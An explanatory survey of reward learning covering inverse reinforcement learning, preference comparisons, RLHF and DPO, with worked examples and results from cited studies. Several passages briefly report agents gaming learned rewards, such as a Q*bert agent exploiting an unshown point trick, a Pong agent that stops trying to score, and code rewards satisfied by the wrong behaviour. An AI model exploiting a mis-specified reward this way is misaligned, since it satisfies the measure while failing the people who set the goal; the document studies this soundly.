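Real problems have too many candidate rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk through the space of rewards, visiting each region in proportion to its probability. They also proved that if an agent must settle on one policy, the policy that is optimal for the average reward has the highest expected return. Choosing a policy this way would send Alice's robot through the lava, so an agent that must avoid rare disasters needs a more cautious rule.

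### Maximum entropy

Brian Ziebart and three colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008 and used it to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Many different mixtures of paths can match a demonstrator's feature totals, and feature matching gives no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart's group chose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as spread out as possible while still matching. When each action has a certain result, that distribution is

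P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z(w),

where f(path) is the path's feature totals and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible paths. This is noisy-rational choice between whole paths, with β = 1. The weights that make the demonstrations most probable are also the ones that match the features. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, state this in general terms: when the reward is linear in the features, fitting it by maximum likelihood is the dual of the maximum-entropy problem, so the two have the same solution.

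The average log-probability of the demonstrations is w·f_E − log Z(w), where f_E is the demonstrator's average feature totals. Differentiating log Z(w) gives the average features that the model itself predicts, so the gradient is

f_E − Σ P(path) × f(path).

The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the reward weights w is the demonstrator's feature counts minus the model's. If the demonstrator crosses less mud than the model predicts, the weight on mud goes down. The updates stop when the counts match, and because the log-probability is concave in w, they can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global.

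For the walker, the probability of the dry path divided by that of the muddy path is exp(M − 2L). An 80% share makes this ratio 4, so

M − 2L = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

One equation can't determine two unknowns, but an algorithm that starts with zero weights will still return an answer. It first predicts an even split, which gives an average length of 3 and mud on half the trips. The walker's trips have an average length of 3.6 and mud on 20% of them, so the gradient is +0.6 for length and −0.3 for mud. Every later step goes in the same direction, and the algorithm stops at M ≈ 0.28 and L ≈ −0.55. These costs reproduce the 80% exactly, but the negative L implies that the walker likes distance.

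A second situation lets us solve for both L and M. Suppose a flood lengthens the dry path to 6, and the walker now takes each path half the time. The two paths must then have equal costs, so 6L = 2L + M, or M = 4L, which means mud is as bad as four extra units of length. Together with the first equation, this gives L ≈ 0.69 and M ≈ 2.77. The unit of these costs still depends on the assumption that β = 1. A later section discusses whether more varied behaviour can always resolve such ambiguities.

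Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL can predict different behaviour from the same reward. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a shop, one starting to the left and two starting to the right. Ramachandran and Amir's model applies noise to each action, so it predicts that half the walkers turn left and a quarter take each route on the right. Ziebart's model applies noise to whole paths, so it predicts that a third take each route. When actions have partly random outcomes, the path formula is only an approximation, because demonstrators don't fully control which path they follow. Ziebart later developed a version for that case.

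### Neural networks and the inner loop

Testing a candidate reward takes a lot of computation in all of these algorithms. They must work out how an agent with that reward would behave, which is itself a planning or reinforcement learning problem. Feature matching solves one such problem per round, Bayesian IRL one per candidate, and maximum-entropy IRL one per gradient step. This is practical on a small map, where dynamic programming can sum over all paths efficiently. But a robot arm with continuous joint angles has infinitely many paths, so the exact sum is infeasible to compute. Feature-based methods also need someone to choose the features, which is much of the work that learning the reward was meant to avoid.

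Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Abbeel published in 2016, tackled both difficulties. A neural network computes the cost c of a path directly from the robot's states and actions, so nobody has to pick features. The method estimates Z from N sampled paths:

Z ≈ (1/N) × Σⱼ exp(−c(pathⱼ)) / q(pathⱼ).

Here q(path) is the probability that the sampler produces that path, and dividing by it corrects for paths that the sampler favours. The estimate is poor if the sampler rarely finds low-cost paths, so the researchers used a policy as the sampler and improved it against the current cost as they learned the cost. This avoids solving a full planning problem after every change to the cost. They used the method to teach a real robot to place dishes in a rack and to pour.

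Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in the same year. GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the agent's, and trains the agent to take steps that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. If the agent succeeds completely, the classifier can do no better than chance and no longer contains a reusable reward.

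In 2018, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Levine changed the classifier so that a reward survives. In their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the classifier's estimate that a step came from the demonstrator is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)),

where f is a neural network and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent would take that action. The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The first term is the learned reward, and the second encourages the agent to keep its behaviour varied. The full method splits f into a reward for the state itself and a shaping term that cancels out along a path. Fu and colleagues did this so that the reward would still work when the environment changed, and they tested it on a simulated four-legged robot after disabling two of its legs.

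### Inferring a goal or copying actions

Behaviour cloning is a simpler way to use demonstrations than inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It copies the demonstrator by training a policy to predict their action in each demonstrated state, and it needs no reward, planning or further contact with the environment. In contrast, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that IRL usually assumes the learner can try out its behaviour in the environment or in a model of it.

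When a learner copies demonstrations, a small error takes it to a state slightly outside them, where its next prediction is worse, and the errors accumulate. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe this mismatch between the states seen in training and those met in use, known as covariate shift, as one of the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies. Suppose the policy goes wrong with probability ε at each of T steps, and one mistake can spoil all the steps that remain. The expected number of spoiled steps can then approach ε·T²/2, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple it.

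An agent with a learned reward can plan its way back from an unfamiliar state and handle choices that the demonstrator never faced. Suppose the walker must choose between a dry path of length 10 and a path of length 3 with two muddy stretches. If each muddy stretch carries the same penalty as the earlier one, the two paths have total penalties of 6.93 and 7.62, and the model predicts that the walker will take the dry path on two trips out of three. The record of the walker's earlier choices contains nothing comparable. A learned reward can also help when the learner can't perform the demonstrated actions. Gammelli and colleagues mention this as a common problem when a human demonstrates for a robot with a different body.

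Inferring a reward doesn't always have this advantage over copying, since a wrong reward can also make an agent act badly in unfamiliar states. The case against copying has also weakened. Zeng and colleagues repeat the classic result about quadratic losses, but they also cite recent work in which cloning does not deteriorate on long tasks if training minimises the prediction error exactly. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee an exact minimum, and they say nobody has yet studied how much the remaining error matters.

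### Demonstrations for language models

Text generation fits the same framework. Sun and van der Schaar describe the state as the text so far, an action as the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition as appending that token. The transitions are therefore known and deterministic, which removes one of the usual obstacles to IRL and leaves only the reward unknown.

Developers usually train a language model on demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning that adjusts the model to make expert responses to a set of prompts more probable. Zeng and colleagues turn this into IRL by requiring the model's policy to be the best one for some reward function minus a penalty for straying from a reference model. The problem then has two levels, with an outer search for the reward and an inner search for the policy that is best under it.

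One practical algorithm alternates between updating the reward model and updating the language model. The language model writes a response to each prompt, and the reward model learns to score the expert's response above it. The language model then trains by reinforcement learning on the new scores, and the cycle repeats. Like the maximum-entropy gradient, the reward update compares the expert's behaviour with the model's. The procedure also resembles RLHF, except that it always treats the expert's response as the preferred one, which is reasonable only if the expert writes better than the model.

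Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning already contains a reward. They read the model's raw score for each possible next token as Q(s, a), the return from adding token a to the text s. Let V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)). The model's probability for a token then satisfies log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Without discounting, Q(s, a) equals the token's reward r(s, a) plus V(s′), where s′ is the text with the token added. Combining the two gives

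log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Over a whole response, the V terms cancel except for one that depends only on the prompt, so the response's log-probability is its total reward minus that term. Li and colleagues prove that fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, an IRL method that searches over Q instead of over rewards. The result is a dense reward, with a value for each token instead of one for the whole response.

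The formula holds for any language model, however it was trained, because any set of probabilities is noisy-rational for some reward. The proof therefore doesn't show that the recovered reward is what the demonstrators cared about. Using it directly also causes trouble. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a longer response tends to have a lower total, and a model trained on these values learns to stop early. Li and colleagues instead reward each token by

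log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s),

where π_half is a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. This favours whatever the second half of the training made more likely, and further training pushes the model in the same direction.

A single example, a maths problem about overtime pay, illustrates the reward. Changing a multiplier in a correct answer from 1.2 to 2.2 gave the wrong digit a low reward, while most of the other tokens kept roughly the same values.

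In the main experiment, four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 100,000 prompts and responses, then trained further on the recovered reward with the same prompts. GPT-4o compared their responses to three sets of instructions with those of the models that had only been fine-tuned. The further-trained models won between 55% and 67% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Without the halfway copy, their win rate fell to between 40% and 51%. Giving the whole reward at the end of the response, rather than token by token, lowered the win rate by only about 1 to 6 percentage points on three of the models, but removed the gain entirely on the fourth, Mistral-7B.

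The improvement over plain fine-tuning is consistent, but it is not strong evidence about human goals, because language models wrote some of the responses in the data and a language model judged the results. Li and colleagues also prove a safety bound. If further training raises the recovered return by m, it raises the true return by at least m − 2Hδ, where H is the length of the response in tokens and δ is the largest error in any token's reward. For a 500-token response, a δ of 0.01 subtracts 10 from the guaranteed gain, so the bound is useful only when the recovered reward is extremely accurate.

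### Rewards returned as code

A neural reward can be hard to check, because nobody can tell what it rewards by reading it. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write the reward as a Python program. Most of the reward-writing systems in the previous section start from a description of the task, but *GRACE* can work from demonstrations alone.

GRACE first shows a language model some states from expert demonstrations and some from an agent that acts at random. The language model drafts a set of programs meant to give high values to the expert states and low values to the others. An evolutionary search then improves these programs. In each round, GRACE scores the programs with AIRL's classifier formula and picks parents, favouring those with high scores. It shows the language model each parent's code and some states that the parent scored badly, and the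 language model writes a revised version. GRACE keeps the best programs. If necessary, it trains an agent on the winning reward and adds that agent's behaviour to the negative examples before searching again.

Sapora and colleagues first tested GRACE on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". With eight expert demonstrations per task, the programs gave every expert state in the test data a higher value than every negative state. The search needed no reinforcement learning here, so it avoided the computationally heavy inner loop. But this measure of accuracy depends only on the order of the values. On one task, which required opening two doors, the agent got stuck partway even though the reward identified success correctly. It learned to finish only after the language model added intermediate rewards that rose along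 the expert's path.

Agents trained on GRACE's rewards did at least as well as GAIL on all 20 tasks, although GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per task. The GRACE agents succeeded more often than agents trained on the true reward on seven tasks, equally often on nine and less often on four. They could do better because the true reward was sparse, while GRACE's programs could reward progress along the way.

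BabyAI is public, so the language model may have seen its code before. Sapora and colleagues therefore invented three new tasks, where the results were weaker. On one, GRACE's agents succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents given the true reward. On the other two, GRACE's agents did no better than agents given the true reward, which succeeded 9% of the time on one and never on the other.

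They also tested GRACE on four simulated robots that learn to move. The table gives average returns under the true reward, with GAIL and AIRL given 200 demonstrations.

| Robot | Trained on the true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
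| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

Sapora and colleagues claim that GRACE consistently matches or outperforms the other methods, but on the humanoid both neural methods clearly outperformed it. The researchers suspect that the language model handles the long lists of numbers describing the humanoid's state poorly. On the walker, the differences between methods are small compared with the variation between runs. Finding a reward for one robot took about 2,000 calls to a language model.

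The BabyAI demonstrations came from a program that solves the tasks optimally. Only the third test used recordings of people, who set timers and used the stopwatch in a phone's clock app. From 28 recordings, GRACE again separated the successful states from the others, though the negative examples came from other apps, which made them easier to tell apart. The reward program for setting a timer gives 0.2 for opening the right tab, partial credit for each correct leading digit, and 100 for the full time. Anyone reading the program can see that it gives the 100 whether or not the timer is running, and decide whether that suits the task.

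A reward written as readable code can still be wrong. On the two-door task, GRACE often produced rewards that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. When the task was to move two balls into opposite rooms, it sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. The expert demonstrations satisfied both these rewards and the intended ones. Sapora and colleagues say such errors are easily fixed with a relevant negative example, such as one in which the agent drops a ball in the wrong room.

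## How is a reward learned from comparisons?

Inverse reinforcement learning needs somebody who can do the task, and for some tasks nobody can. Steering every joint of a one-legged robot through a backflip would be very hard, but anyone can watch two clips of the robot and say which looks more like a backflip. Comparison-based methods infer a reward function from many such judgments.

### The Bradley–Terry model

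Most of these methods use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a reward r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. This is noisy-rational choice between two options, with β set to 1. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

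Zeng and colleagues give a common justification for the formula. Suppose a person perceives each option's reward with a random error and picks whichever option seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the formula follows exactly. Other error distributions give other formulas, and nobody has shown that human errors generally follow the Gumbel distribution. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the model a useful approximation that often works well.

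To fit a reward model, researchers train a neural network to make the observed answers as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the winner 2 points above the loser and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below, so training mostly corrects pairs the network ranks in the wrong order.

Suppose people prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons, and let d be the reward gap between them. The average loss is −0.73 × log σ(d) − 0.27 × log σ(−d), and its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − 0.73. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted win rate equals the observed one, which gives

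d = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.0.

If people also prefer B to C in 88% of comparisons, the gap between B and C is ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2.0. The gap between A and C is then about 3.0, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to C in σ(3.0) ≈ 95% of comparisons, even if nobody has compared the two.

The answers in this example were ordinal, because people only said which option was better, but the learned rewards are cardinal, with B further above C than A is above B. The model infers the size of each gap from how often people disagreed, treating a nearly even split as a small gap and a lopsided one as a large gap. However, an option can win consistently even when the difference matters little, as a later section explains.

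The method can't measure distance this way unless the answers sometimes disagree. If A always beats B and B always beats C, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between their rewards grow, so no finite gap is best. The answers then fix only the order, and the gaps depend on when training stops and how heavily it penalises large rewards. Answers can also be too inconsistent for any set of rewards to fit exactly. If people did compare A with C and A won only 80% of the time, no three rewards could match all three win rates, and the fitted model would be a compromise.

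In practice, a dataset may contain only one answer for each pair, so there is no win rate to match directly. The network has to pool information from similar pairs, so its estimates of distance depend partly on which pairs it treats as similar.

### The 2017 experiment

Researchers had already learned rewards from comparisons on small problems, often with hand-coded features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep neural networks. Their system ran three processes at once. An agent practised the task, using a reward model's predictions as its reward. The system showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's recent behaviour, and the person chose one, called them equally good, or said they couldn't be compared. The reward model kept training on all the usable answers so far.

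The network gives a reward to every step, and the value of a clip is the sum of its steps' rewards:

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ(total reward of clip 1 − total reward of clip 2).

The person judges whole clips, and the network has to infer which steps made one better. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. They averaged the predictions of several networks and asked the person about the pairs of clips on which those networks disagreed most. Choosing pairs this way made the results worse on some tasks.

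The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games. They hid each task's true reward function from the agent and used it only to score the agent's performance. They also removed less obvious clues to the goal, such as an episode ending when the robot falls over. Most of the human labellers were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison, and labelling for a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours.

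On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic answers to equally efficient. The synthetic answers came from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 synthetic answers, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success.

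The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved substantially on most games but often fell short of agents trained on the true reward. On Q\*bert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, human comparisons worked better than the true reward did with the same type of learning algorithm. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but the labellers favoured any progress towards overtaking.

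The human-feedback results came from a single run per task, and one of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the robotics tasks, so the small differences in results between human and synthetic answers are uncertain. But the main finding, that a few hours of comparisons can replace a reward function on many of these tasks, doesn't depend on those differences.

The researchers also taught behaviours that had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers judged these clips themselves and showed the results as videos because there was no true score to report.

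Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also trained the reward model on the exact true reward of each clip, to test whether comparisons would still be useful if scores were perfect. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in scale that the reward model had trouble predicting them. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither type of data was consistently better.

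The program that gave the synthetic answers never disagreed with itself, so it made no errors from which distances could be estimated. Comparisons between sums can also reveal distances. Suppose a vacuum robot's owner always prefers a clip in which the robot cleans up a spill to one in which it cleans two dusty patches, but prefers three dusty patches to the spill. If driving is worth nothing, the spill must be worth between two and three patches. With enough varied clips, perfectly consistent answers can pin down the relative sizes of the rewards quite closely, provided that the value of a clip is a sum.

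When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on for a long time. New comparisons of the agent's current behaviour let people correct such mistakes as they appear.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Comparisons can also improve inverse reinforcement learning. Standard methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so they tend to reproduce the demonstrator's mistakes. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) instead looked for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. An agent that maximises such a reward can, in principle, outperform every demonstration.

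The T-REX method starts with a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It cuts them into short pieces and trains a network with the Bradley–Terry loss to give a higher total reward to pieces from better demonstrations. Some of the resulting comparisons are wrong, because a poor demonstration can contain a good stretch, but cutting up the demonstrations turns a handful of rankings into thousands of training pairs. An agent then trains on the learned reward with no further human input. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits the data, because it would give every demonstration the same total.

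For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents and ranked them by their true scores. The network's input was the screen with the score hidden. The table compares the best demonstration's score with those of T-REX and GAIL, the imitation method that trains an agent to produce behaviour a classifier labels as the demonstrator's. For T-REX and GAIL, the table gives the average score from the best of three training runs.

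| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. To test the learned reward itself, Brown and colleagues compared predicted and true returns on play much better than any demonstration. The two agreed well in five games. In Pong, the network had learned to give long games higher rewards, which fitted the ranking but didn't lead to a clear win. In Q\*bert, the predictions were poor even though the agent's score was very high. The agent had found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of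 the demonstrations showed, so its score is weak evidence that T-REX had inferred the goal.

The results were weaker with human data. When online workers ranked the same demonstrations by watching pairs of videos, their majority choices agreed with the true ranking on only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In another test, with true rankings of novice human players, it beat the best player in three of five games.

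### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere soon applied the 2017 method to language models, first for tasks such as summarising text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows a wide range of instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Their procedure became the standard form of RLHF.

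"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) began with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts with responses that contractors had written. The researchers then collected comparisons by having contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs and is much faster than judging each pair separately. They trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Finally, they trained the language model to write responses that the reward model scored highly, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

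The reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it has seen, so the last step also penalises the policy for moving away from the fine-tuned model, known as the reference. For a prompt x and response y, the policy π maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, not the reliability of a person's choices. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref.

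Contractors preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and the reward models predicted their choices with similar accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

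This version of RLHF gives one reward to a whole response, so its reward model can't learn the distances between rewards by comparing different sums of them, as the one in the 2017 experiment could. It learns them instead from disagreement between labellers and similarities between responses. The distances still matter because they determine how strongly training favours each response.

For example, suppose A, B and C from the worked example are the only possible responses to a prompt, with rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. With β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%. If B's reward were 1 instead of 2, the ranking would be the same, but the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%.

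### Direct preference optimisation

PPO is complicated to run because it needs several large networks and the language model has to keep writing new responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The derivation starts by finding the best policy for a given reward. For one prompt, define

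π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β × log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β × log Z(x).

If we substitute this into the RLHF objective, the terms with π_ref cancel, and the objective for any policy π becomes

β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

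The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π\*. The percentages in the example above come from the formula for π\*.

Computing Z(x) directly is impractical because a language model can write an astronomical number of responses. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt. The term β × log Z(x) therefore cancels:

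r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β × log[π\*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β × log[π\*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)].

In the example, β is 1, so the reward gap between A and B is ln(0.705 / 0.333) − ln(0.260 / 0.333) ≈ 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.0, the same gap that the 73% win rate implied. This calculation recovers the reward gap from the policy's probabilities, so the policy can serve as the reward model.

DPO puts this difference into the usual loss and trains the language model directly. With y_w as the preferred response and y_l as the other, the loss is

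−log σ(β × log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β × log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The update is larger when the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, and without this weighting the language model can degenerate.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In a test on summarizing forum posts, GPT-4 picked DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. Human judges preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of direct comparisons, although the DPO responses in that test were sampled slightly more randomly. The advantages are modest and the models are small by today's standards, but DPO is a much simpler procedure.

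DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. If disagreement is a poor measure of distance, the error directly distorts the policy's probabilities. DPO in its basic form also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody compares the new responses that the model learns to write during training. The Pong agent that stopped trying to score is a reason for caution about this. Rafailov and colleagues left open how far DPO might over-optimise its implicit reward.

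### Human comparisons in current training

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, gives the usual order of training as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. In preference training, a neural network trained to predict human preferences judges the responses more often than a person does. The network still depends on human comparisons, but one set of comparisons can train it to judge many new responses.

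Checkable rewards have replaced the reward model for much of the training in mathematics and programming. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out that they don't extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. Sun and van der Schaar consider human preferences especially useful for tasks such as general conversation, where a definitive measure of quality is hard or impossible to write down.

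Developers also have language models make some of these comparisons in place of people, which is much cheaper. The reward model then learns from the AI judge's win rates, so any bias or overconfidence in the judge changes the gaps between rewards as well as their order. For this reason, according to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), many systems still use some human supervision to anchor quality.

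Another approach gives an AI judge a rubric (a list of explicit criteria) and combines its verdicts into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, though one that depends heavily on the judge. It also brings back the problem of deciding how much each criterion should count. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses human comparisons to train both the model that writes the rubrics and the judge that applies them. The judge scores each response separately, and training rewards it for giving the higher score to the response people preferred.

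Researchers also continue to collect comparisons and look for new sources of them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) provides human comparisons across many tasks and languages, and uses them to train both ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models and generative ones, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) extracts comparisons from the normal behaviour of a community instead of asking labellers. It uses them to train models to judge and propose research ideas, which have no answer key.

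According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), comparisons remain popular partly because they are simple and fit neatly into probabilistic models of choice. The book also warns against treating them as ground truth, because reasonable people disagree and a labeller may prefer a confident but wrong answer.

It is hard to tell how much of the preference data behind the leading models still comes from people. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text used in training. The entry doesn't specify whether people or AI systems made the judgements.

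## What do demonstrations and comparisons each contribute?

A person teaching a robot may show it how to do a task, later say which of two attempts was better, and switch it off when it heads for a vase. To learn from all of this feedback, an algorithm must relate each piece to the same reward function. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) does this by treating every kind of feedback as a noisy-rational choice from a set of options, with a different set for each kind.

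### Feedback as a choice from a set

A reward function applies to the robot's behaviour, so each option c must correspond to something the robot could do. Jeon and colleagues call this correspondence the grounding and write it ψ(c). If r(ψ(c)) is the return of that behaviour, the probability that a person picks c from the set C is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum covers every option c′ in C.

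Suppose a robot has to reach its dock on the far side of a rug, and β is 1. Driving around the rug has a return of 3, driving across it 2, staying at the start 0, and stopping on the rug −1. In a demonstration, the person steers the robot and can choose any of the four. The probability that they choose to drive around is e³ / (e³ + e² + e⁰ + e⁻¹), or about 70%. In a comparison between driving around and driving across, the denominator has only e³ and e², and the probability is about 73%.

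An instruction to stop is also a choice between two options. If the robot has just driven onto the rug, the person can let it carry on, for a return of 2, or switch it off where it is, for a return of −1. The probability of switching it off is about 5%. Under another candidate reward, the wheels stain the rug and driving across has a return of −4, so the probability of switching the robot off is 95%. If the person switches it off, the second candidate becomes 20 times more probable relative to the first.

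In a comparison, the person sees both options, so the researcher knows what they chose between. When a person demonstrates a task or stops the robot, the researcher has to guess what the options were, and a wrong guess distorts the inference. For example, if the remote control can't steer tightly enough to get around a rug, a demonstration that crosses it is no evidence that the person likes that route.

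The same formula covers less obvious kinds of feedback. Inverse reward design is a special case in which the options are the reward functions a designer might have written. A spoken instruction is a choice among the things the person might have said. A robot that hears "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but somebody who wanted that would probably have told it to stay still. A carpet nobody has walked on is also evidence of what people want, because they must have chosen to walk around it.

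Researchers still use the framework. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Researchers also keep proposing new kinds of feedback. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a person can correct a robot by moving something in the scene instead of pushing the robot's arm.

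The algorithm combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, assuming that each piece depends only on the reward and not on the others. Each kind of feedback can have its own β, since a person may be better at comparing behaviours than at demonstrating them.

### Information, effort and skill

The information a robot can expect from a piece of feedback is its uncertainty about what the person will choose, minus the uncertainty it would still have if it knew the reward. This is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. A comparison has only two answers, so it provides at most one bit, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*. A demonstration can provide more because it rules out many alternatives at once. In the rug example, a demonstration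 can reveal whether the person cares about reaching the dock, because they could have stopped short, whereas a comparison of two routes that both end at the dock can't.

This advantage depends on how well the person demonstrates. Suppose a building has 20 routes and there are four equally likely reward functions. Each gives a value of 1 to a different route and 0 to all the others, so 16 routes are worth 0 under every reward function. The table shows the expected information from a demonstration and from a comparison between two of the other four routes.

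| Reliability of the person | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 2.0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| β = 1 | 0.04 bits | 0.08 bits |

At β = 10, the person almost always demonstrates the best route, which identifies the reward function. At β = 1, the person demonstrates one of the 16 bad routes nearly three times out of four, and the robot learns nothing from these. The comparison is more informative here because it leaves out the bad routes.

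Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found this reversal in simulated grid worlds and explained it with a similar example. Demonstrations were more informative when the simulated person was highly rational, and comparisons were more informative when the person acted very suboptimally. The reversal occurred even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback.

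In practice, β is often lower for demonstrations because demonstrating takes more skill than comparing. People also may not want the robot to copy them. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

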